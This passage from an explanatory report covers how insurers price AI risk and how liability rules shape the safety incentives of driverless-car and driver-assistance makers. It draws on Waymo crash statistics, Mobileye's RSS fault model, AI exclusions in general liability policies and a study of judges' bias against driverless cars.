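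Deductibles also counter moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Without insurance, each injury costs this company $470,000 on average. With full cover at a fixed premium, preventing an injury saves it nothing until the policy comes up for renewal. The deductible restores $70,000 of the incentive. To restore the rest, the insurer would have to notice when the company becomes safer and cut its next premium.

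The first step in pricing AI insurance, estimating losses, is the hardest because there are few past claims and they go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the system instead. An insurer would run it on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and have specialists attack it to estimate how badly it could fail. The insurer would multiply the result by how much the customer uses the system, then adjust for the design, the industry and the chance that one fault will hit many customers at once. That last adjustment could be large, since three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

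### How far to trust a firm's own record

When a firm does have a claims record, the insurer has to decide how much of it is luck. Actuaries blend the firm's own claim rate with the average for a wider pool, using a credibility weight, Z:

Estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × pool rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, such as miles driven. K is large when claims are mostly random or when the firms in the pool hardly differ, because insurers then learn little about a firm from its own record. As w grows, Z approaches 1 and nearly all the weight goes to the firm's own record.

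Suppose a pool of van fleets has 4 claims per million miles, and K is 3 million miles. A new firm drives 1 million miles and has 2 claims. The firm's own record gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, so the insurer expects 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5 claims per million miles. If the firm keeps the same rate for 9 million miles, the weight rises to 0.75 and the estimate falls to 2.5.

The blend protects a careful firm from one unlucky year, but it also delays the reward for safety. In this example, a firm with half the normal claim rate pays 87.5% of the normal price at first and 62.5% after 9 million miles. A dangerous newcomer is likewise undercharged at first, and everyone else in the pool covers the difference.

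### Pricing Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars should be among the easiest AI systems to price, because crashes are visible and companies have to report them. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied credibility weighting to 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars between June 2025 and April 2026. Based on the company's published totals, the cars drove an estimated 116 million miles in that time, which gives a pooled rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

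| City | Million miles | Crashes | Own rate | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so even in Phoenix the local record gets slightly less than half the weight. Austin's crash rate was three and a half times that of Phoenix, but its blended rate is 40% higher. These rates include crashes of any kind, regardless of fault. Jang puts the rate of liability claims roughly ten times lower, so an insurer using only claims would have much less data.

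The formula also assumes that the underlying risk stays the same. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims predict next year's fairly well, but a software release can change every car in a fleet at once. An insurer that still counts the miles driven before the release is pricing software the cars no longer run, but if it discards those miles, it loses most of its evidence. If it counted only 10 million miles driven by the Phoenix cars since an update, their weight would fall from 0.46 to 0.15 with the same K, and a real improvement would barely affect the price.

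Jang tried to account for this by adding a term for the software version, but the public reports contain only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes. An insurer would need the operator's log of software releases and mileage. Without it, a price would be very uncertain. For example, the forecast for a launch in Miami has a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. The middle estimate, 0.68, is far below the rate in any existing city because the forecasting formula leaves out the software term. It would be about six times higher if the formula included the estimated effect of the main version.

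### The end of "silent" cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it like any others. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake many times. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line passes a whole run of defective goods, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

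In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property.

| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
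| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from finished products and completed work |

Insurers moved quickly to get permission to use AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 4,078 state filings of these exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 in force. The count came from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington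 think tank CSIS.

These figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover, because a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and one insurer can file the same form in dozens of states. The 2,369 filings therefore do not fully support the headline about "thousands" of policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler (2026) asked him for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Most insurers were still silent on AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Insurers are also not reacting to a large number of payouts. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in October, according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh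 CEO Says*.

The ISO definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses". Chatbots clearly qualify, but it is debatable whether a hospital alarm that produces a risk score or software that steers a car does. General liability policies usually leave road accidents and medical malpractice to other insurance anyway, so the new forms matter most for chatbots and office software.

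An exclusion can improve a company's incentives because the company must pay the full cost of excluded claims itself. But it also gives the company a reason to keep poor records. The CG 40 47 exclusion can apply even when AI played only a small part in a loss, so a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose cover for a later claim. A company may therefore prefer not to log where it used AI, even though its engineers would need the log to find the fault.

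### What the specialist policies ask for

A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. According to CSIS, CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley makes cover conditional on answers to questions about how a company governs its AI. Trout's post for the Institute for Law & AI lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among AIUC's rivals. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million, which is small compared with lawsuits that run into billions.

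Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask whether an AI system deals with the public, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, who is responsible for its risks, and whether those people understand the system. They also advise underwriters to look for controls, including input and output filters, a way to return to an earlier version, pre-launch test results, records of incidents and near misses, and a procedure for handing a case to a human. Actual policies may require much less.

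Insurers can also rely on a published standard, but these standards differ greatly in how much they require of a product. Trout and colleagues compare how four of them address invented answers, or "hallucinations".

| Standard | Publisher | What it asks for on invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Filters that check answers against sources, citations for users, and a pass in outside tests |
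| AI Risk Management Framework | The US standards agency, NIST | Recommended ways to measure and reduce them, all voluntary |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | General checks on output, with no particular method |
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | General testing, with no mention of invented answers |

AIUC-1 is the closest thing to an insurer's requirement that engineers would have to build something to meet, and its tests are repeated every quarter. AIUC wrote it and employs three of the comparison's authors, who disclose this. There is still no well-documented case of a company changing an AI product to get insurance, but older kinds of insurance suggest it could happen. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

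Some of these controls protect the insurer more reliably than the public. An underwriter who charges less for a system that only makes recommendations will encourage companies to leave the last step to a person, even if that person has no time to catch mistakes. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often staff overrule the system, which is much more useful because a reviewer who never overrules anything may not be reviewing. They also say one advantage of a standard is that an insurer can refuse a claim if the customer's certificate has lapsed. That gives the customer a reason to keep the certificate, but if the customer is short of money, a refusal can leave the injured person with nothing.

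### Do insurers reduce harm?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. To price a policy, an insurer has to find out what causes harm and which precautions are worth their cost, and it loses money if it gets this wrong. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often fail in this role. They argued that insurers compete by charging too little, don't coordinate with one another, and sometimes help customers avoid liability through token compliance or by hiding information.

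The usual example of insurers making a technology safer is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. In 1996 it published a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires from electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Houses changed in many other ways over those years, and insurers no longer fund the laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of how much insurers contributed.

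Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers tried to judge a company's security with long questionnaires that missed the technical details. Brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also failed to foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and afterward they doubled or tripled many premiums.

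Others view the same history more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to your phone, an industry norm. Trout and colleagues note that some cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than others. The gap in that share between the best and worst quarters of the market grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%.

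This evidence is suggestive at best. An insurer can keep payouts low by choosing careful customers, charging more or contesting claims, none of which prevents an attack. Companies that buy cyber insurance may also have been better run before they bought it. Trout and colleagues reply that good pricing can't explain differences this large, which is plausible, but they haven't separated the effect of improved security from the selection of safer companies.

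Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the effect of insurance on safety depends on whether an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. He expects insurers to do most good where companies would otherwise be careless, for instance because they could not pay for a disaster or are racing competitors. He expects less for small risks and for products that injure their own buyers, since customers already push companies towards safety. The result also depends on how well the insurer can predict the risk and monitor the policyholder. Trout thinks insurers could reduce harm from the most advanced AI, but probably only if a carefully designed law required its developers to buy cover. He discloses that he works at AIUC and states that the company did not pay for the research.

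The two camps are small. Schwarcz co-wrote both of the sceptical works, and Trout wrote or led two of the hopeful ones. The camps also agree on more than the titles of their works suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model driverless car crashes well, because crashes are frequent enough to count and hard to hide. They doubt that insurers can do the same for a chatbot that fails to respond to a suicidal user or an AI agent that transfers money by mistake.

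Both sides' arguments also depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance without liability was unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they do. An insurer has no reason to prevent injuries that won't lead to claims, so it would not demand the $3 million software change that the hypothetical company turned down.

### Lawyers or safety engineers

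An insurer can also reduce its payouts by improving its customers' legal defences. Suppose that the hypothetical company's insurer spends $300,000 a year on lawyers who take charge of every incident from the first day, and that this lowers the chance of having to pay on a claim from 70% to 40%. With one claim a year and an average payment of $1.2 million, the insurer saves

0.30 × $1.2 million = $360,000.

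It comes out $60,000 ahead, and the same two people get hurt each year.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers brought in lawyers early so that plaintiffs would have a harder time obtaining the findings of an investigation. Some of those lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, fearing the information would come up in court. As a result, insurers often could not learn from their own claims files which safeguards worked, so they couldn't sensibly reward customers for adopting them.

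Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, accept much of this. They write that policyholders and insurers sometimes find lawyers "more attractive than safety engineers", and that companies bury findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. They see no reason why AI would be different. They base this prediction on cyber insurance, and evidence about AI incidents is still lacking, but the motive is the same one that led GM to tell its staff to avoid the word "defect". They propose making a detailed technical report a condition of settling any large claim. A company's lawyers would have good reason to object unless the law also protected such reports from use in court.

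### Firms that can't pay and firms that don't need insurance

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. Weil explains in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once damages exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, any further harm costs the company nothing.

Insurance can make a firm whose potential liability exceeds its assets more careful, despite moral hazard, if the coverage limit is high enough. Suppose a start-up has $5 million in assets, and its software has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage, for which it would be fully liable. The expected harm is $2 million a year, and a fix that removes the risk would cost $600,000 a year.

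| Cover | Expected yearly loss to the firm and its insurer | Does the fix pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | No |
| $50 million | $550,000 | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | Yes |

With the largest policy, the insurer would gain by requiring the fix or offering a large enough discount for it. But specialist insurers offer only up to about $50 million in cover, and the start-up has little reason to want more. It would have to pay at least $2 million a year in premiums, or $600,000 for the fix, when it expects to lose only $50,000 of its assets. It might buy some cover because its business customers insist on it, but otherwise only a legal requirement would make it buy enough.

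Very large companies often self-insure, carrying much of the risk themselves. CSIS reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A company that pays its own claims has no moral hazard and keeps the full saving from every claim it prevents, but no outside underwriter inspects its work. Some large companies set up their own insurer, known as a captive, which does not pool their risk with anyone else's. Trout would not let such a captive satisfy an insurance requirement.

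According to CSIS, AI suppliers cap what they will owe to the businesses that use their models, so any loss above the cap falls on those businesses, and some of it on their customers. A small firm that puts a chatbot on its website may therefore be liable for a fault in a model it did not build and cannot inspect, and its general liability policy may exclude generative AI.

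## Driverless cars: avoiding crashes and avoiding fault

An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human supervising. When one of these cars crashes, the company behind it can't blame a driver, but it can still blame other people on the road. Its legal bill therefore depends less on how many crashes its cars are in than on how many a court would say they caused. Safer driving usually lowers both numbers, but either can fall without the other. One company has published a mathematical model that guarantees a reduction only in the second.

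### A formula for blame

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving technology, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses the legal duty to use reasonable care in mathematical terms. The model is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car is never in one. On a wide highway, a car can have others in front, behind and on both sides, leaving it no escape if one swerves into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying off the road.

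"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof rather than road testing because testing would take too long. It puts the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and aims to make it a thousand times smaller. At 30 miles an hour, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show it had met this target, and it would have to start again after every software change. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than 1% of that distance.

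RSS has five rules. The car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where it can't see far, and must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule depends on a safe distance, which is long enough for the rear car to stop in time even if the front car brakes hard and the rear car is accelerating until it reacts:

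Safe distance = R×t + ½×a×t² + (R + a×t)² ÷ (2×b) − F² ÷ (2×m)

R and F are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a time t to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most m. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives the distance it covers while braking, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

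Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 3 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The safe distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If the engineers assume that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², its assumed stopping distance grows to 33.3 metres and the safe distance shrinks to 34.8 metres. The shorter gap lets more traffic through. The last column of the table is calculated for cars 5 metres long that all keep exactly the safe distance.

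| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m | 1,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 68.2 m | 980 |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. In this case, it must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains that whoever failed to respond properly is to blame for a crash.

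Now suppose the car follows at 35 metres and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car does only what the formula requires, it hits the front car at about 18 miles an hour. The rear car is to blame if its engineers assumed the front car could brake at 8 m/s², because it was then following too closely, but not if they assumed 6 m/s², because it then kept its distance and responded properly. In either case, it could have stopped in time by braking as hard as the car in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, describes the braking rate the formula requires of the rear car as the most that is comfortable.

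Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Otherwise a company could reduce the number of crashes that count as its fault, without preventing any, by assuming that other drivers brake gently. A court would not have to accept that assumption, and drivers who hit someone from behind usually get the blame.

### Mobileye's answer to its critics

Some critics saw RSS as a way to make manufacturers immune from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. Amnon Shashua runs Mobileye and helped to write the model, so he is not neutral, but the rules support much of his answer. A car with a green light may not drive into another that has run the red. It may break a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, to escape a collision. If another driver cuts in too closely, it has to brake moderately even though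 the other driver caused the danger. Mobileye also admits that RSS can put all the blame on the car with the right of way in cases where most people would partly blame the other driver, which a rule written to minimise the company's liability would not do.

When every option ends in a crash, RSS can forbid the safer one. Suppose a truck crosses into the path of a driverless car. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger has a 30% chance of dying. If it swerves, it will scrape a car in the next lane, with a 1% chance that someone dies. RSS forbids swerving because the scrape would be a separate crash that the driverless car had caused.

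Shashua defends the ban by arguing that severity is subjective, and that a car might not detect, say, a baby in the back seat of the vehicle it chose to hit. This objection is reasonable when the two crashes look about equally bad, but much weaker when one is clearly worse, as in the example. However, a ban on all such trades also rules out the kind Casey feared, where a car picks the victim who costs its maker less. Shashua adds that if society wanted to allow a lesser crash, Mobileye could extend the model with "blame transitivity", which would blame whoever started a chain of crashes for all of them.

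Mobileye uses RSS in its own automated driving technology. According to Mobileye, a 2019 Chinese industry standard also uses RSS to define safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. The engineering association IEEE approved a project on safety in automated vehicles' decisions, which became its standard 2846 in 2022. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) made the RSS safe distance part of the reward for a learning program, which put a measure of fault directly into an objective, though only in research. It is harder to find out which cars on public roads follow RSS and what braking their engineers assume.

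### Counting claims, crashes and injuries

A company's fault record can't show whether its cars are safe. Suppose a company has two versions of its software, and cars running each version would be in the following injury crashes over the same distance.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes the company has to pay for | 10 | 5 |
| Crashes another driver has to pay for | 40 | 60 |
| All injury crashes | 50 | 65 |

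Version B, which brakes earlier and harder, halves the company's liability bill but is in 30% more injury crashes. Anyone who counted only liability claims would conclude that it was twice as safe.

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine liability claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Using more than 500,000 claims against human drivers, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated that humans would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the reductions are 88% and 92%. Compared with newer human-driven cars that have features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Luck is unlikely to explain the injury result, even with only two claims. A fleet expected to have seven injury claims would have two or fewer only about 3% of the time, and even seven would be 73% below the human figure.

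The study uses claims as a proxy for collisions that were the car's fault. The low claim rates found in hospitals do not by themselves undermine the comparison, since people injured by human drivers often don't claim either. The comparison would mislead if victims of driverless cars claimed at a different rate. A wealthy company might attract more claims, while a car that records everything around it might discourage doubtful ones. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results.

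*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted crashes regardless of fault. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact with a driverless car to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported. That left 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

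Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying the results to new places or other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates.

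Waymo's own figures cover much more driving. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, again regardless of fault. It put the difference in injury crashes at 841, which implies that its cars had roughly 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

| | What it counts | Does fault matter? | Driverless miles | Result |
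|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re | Liability claims | Yes | 25.3 million | 88% fewer for property, 92% fewer for injury |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes worth reporting to the police | No | 50 million | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | Injury crashes | No | 271 million | 82% fewer |

The three results in this table are not independent, because much of the driving in the first two rows is also in the third. Subtracting one percentage from another would also be a mistake, because the rows count different outcomes and use different human baselines. A dented bumper, for example, can lead to a claim and a police report without anybody getting hurt. Waymo's researchers added an estimate of the crashes that people never report, while Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the driverless side. According to its release notes, Waymo has concentrated since 2025 on serious injuries, airbag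 deployments and crashes with any reported injury, because these measure safety most directly.

Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cause other crashes, but it doesn't show better driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to measure the effect of empty cars using federal reports on all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

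Even so, the results make it unlikely that Waymo has built something like Version B. Claims, crashes and injuries all fell a long way, whereas only claims would have fallen if its cars had mainly shifted blame to other people. The human average is an easy standard to beat because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it is the relevant one for people who would otherwise share the road with those drivers.

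The evidence is much thinner for people outside cars, who are most exposed to a rule about fault. Among the 64 Waymo crashes, one involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. For cyclists, the data are consistent with anything from a rate 62% below the human one to a rate more than three times as high. Federal investigators are looking into a later crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Deaths are also too rare to compare. At the human rate for these areas, about one fatal crash would be expected in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in Waymo's record is weak evidence of a lower rate.

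### Who hits whom from behind

Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit another car from behind with how often they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every rear-end collision between two of them has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.121, meaning they struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck. Because there were so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23.

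This low ratio could reflect very careful driving, but a fleet can also lower its ratio by being hit more often. A fleet that hits 12 cars and gets hit 100 times has a ratio of 0.12, and so does one that hits 24 cars and gets hit 200 times. If a driverless car brakes sharply for a plastic bag, the driver behind may hit the car, and that driver's insurer will usually pay. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would make the ratio look better than it should.

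According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The low ratio therefore comes mostly from hitting fewer cars. The 40% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes, and the data are consistent with anything from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. But they don't suggest that Waymo's cars get rear-ended more often than ordinary ones.

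Driverless cars may still get hit more than they need to. Teoh and colleagues also judged who had mainly contributed to each crash. Among 53 rear-end crashes involving all the companies' cars, including those with a human supervisor, the automated car struck another vehicle in three but was possibly the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the researchers thought the automated car might have been the main contributor even though another vehicle hit it.

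Jang looked for the effect of driving style differently, by checking whether the cars were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias. The test is weak because a car hit halfway through a hard stop is still moving. A better test would compare how sharply driverless cars and human-driven cars in similar traffic were slowing in the seconds before impact.

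In other kinds of crash, driverless cars were stationary far more often than human-driven cars. When two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven car in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the path of another, the figures were 42% and 5%. A driver who hits a stopped car will struggle to blame it. Whether stopping was the safest choice depends on where and why the car stopped, which these figures don't include.

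The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and this affects what researchers find. Jang told a language model to judge from these descriptions which car had struck the other, using only the points of contact. In 26 crashes where separate contact data showed that the driverless car was the striking one, the model identified it as such in only seven. Jang thinks the companies' wording influenced the model, and used the contact data for the main result. Teoh and colleagues relied on people to read the same kind of description, with some text blacked out, and decide which car struck the other and which contributed to the crash. Those readers could have made the same error, though nobody has tested that. A company can cause this error without lying, just by describing the crash from its own car's point of view.

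### A default that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that this probably added to her injuries. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that the cars would stay put after such a crash.

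Pulling over is normally a sensible default after a collision, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. There is no public evidence that Cruise chose this default to limit its liability. The mistake was to apply it without ruling out that someone was under the car, which makes moving far more dangerous than staying. Suppose that staying in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a second crash, with an average loss of $500,000, for an expected loss of $500. If moving the car with someone underneath would cause $5 million of harm, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000, which few cars could establish just after hitting a pedestrian.

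A measure of fault would work badly in this case. The human driver caused the first collision, so under Shashua's optional "blame transitivity" that driver would be blamed for the dragging as well. RSS mainly covers how to avoid a crash, and a car could follow all of its rules up to the impact and still do the most damage afterwards. A regulator who wants to find such defaults has to examine what the car does in the minute after a crash, whoever caused it.

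Cruise's biggest losses came from halting its driverless operations that same month, not from a damages award. In 2024 the federal regulator announced a consent order because the company had failed to report the crash fully. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car were each enough to shut down a driverless car programme. The threat of closure gives a company a strong reason to avoid spectacular injuries, but also a reason to leave the worst details out of its report.

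### Harsher judges

The incentives also depend on how courts treat driverless cars compared with human drivers. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them American trial judges. A taxi had hit a pedestrian after light reflected from a mirrored building fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The accident was otherwise the same, and the judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

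In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas assigned the taxi an average of 52% of the fault when it was driverless and 43% when a person was driving. Victims in those states recover nothing if they bear more than half of the fault, so a pedestrian with a $100,000 loss would get $52,000 under the first average and nothing under the second. Overall, 67% of judges would have let her recover something from the taxi's owner when it was driverless, compared with 51% when a person was driving.

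In the second experiment, fault was clear and the judges decided only how much the pedestrian should get for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the driverless taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, a difference of 29%. The median was $100,000 in both cases. Only 6% of judges awarded nothing when the taxi was driverless, compared with 13% when a human drove. More judges awarded at least $1 million against the driverless taxi, but that difference could be due to chance.

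Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against driverless cars. Their second experiment supports this better than their first, since the same injury to the same person should be worth the same amount. In the first, a judge might reasonably see a driver's moment of blindness as bad luck and a sensor's as a failure of testing. The effect is also not unique to machines. When the human driver was named Bonnie, judges gave her 47% of the fault, a share the researchers could not statistically distinguish from the driverless taxi's. Reading a few paragraphs is a poor substitute for a trial with expert witnesses, and most of the judges had probably never seen a driverless taxi. Their attitudes may soften as the cars become familiar.

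Excess liability could keep a safer technology off the road. If victims of driverless cars recover 31% more often and get 29% more when they do, as the two experiments combined would imply, the company pays about 1.69 times as much per crash. With 68% fewer crashes, its total bill would still be 46% below that of a company with human drivers. But if its cars were only 20% safer, the bill would be 35% higher, and the company might keep its human drivers even though more people would get hurt. It would break even at about 41% fewer crashes. These figures are rough because the calculation mixes two different accidents and ignores the reduction for the victim's own fault, but it suggests that harsh judges would discourage modest improvements in safety far more than large ones.

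Harsher treatment could also do some good. In those three states, a company would have no financial reason to avoid that jaywalker if it expected a judge to put 43% of the fault on its car, but it would have one if it expected 52%. The invented company at the start bore about 19 cents of each dollar of harm, and payments 29% higher would raise that to about 24 cents, which is closer to the true cost but still far below it. But the increase would apply only to driverless cars, and the human drivers they compete with would still pay the lower rate for the same injuries.

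## Driver assistance: keeping the human legally responsible

Unlike driverless taxis, most privately owned cars that can steer themselves have only driver assistance, meaning a human supervises and remains the driver. Carmakers classify these systems on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car controls its steering and speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. Tesla has classed both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the more advanced system it sells to car owners, as Level 2.

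The carmaker chooses the level, and the level depends on who has to watch the road, so a company can sell very capable software at Level 2 and leave the driver responsible for catching its mistakes. Tesla said in a 2016 commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", as quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. No public document shows that Tesla chose Level 2 to limit its liability, and supervision makes sense for any software that still makes mistakes.

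Injured people can still argue that the design was defective. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), takes the view that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect if the company could have foreseen it, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). But a jury now has someone else to blame. Suppose that juries put two thirds of the fault on the driver in cases against the invented company from the first section, and that each party pays only its own share. The company's average payment falls from $1.2 million to $400,000, and the safety improvement that would have saved it $940,000 a year now saves it

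2 × 0.5 × (0.7 × $0.4 million + $0.1 million) = $0.38 million.

The company bears about 8 cents of each dollar of harm instead of 19, with the same software and the same injuries.

### Passing the checks without watching the road

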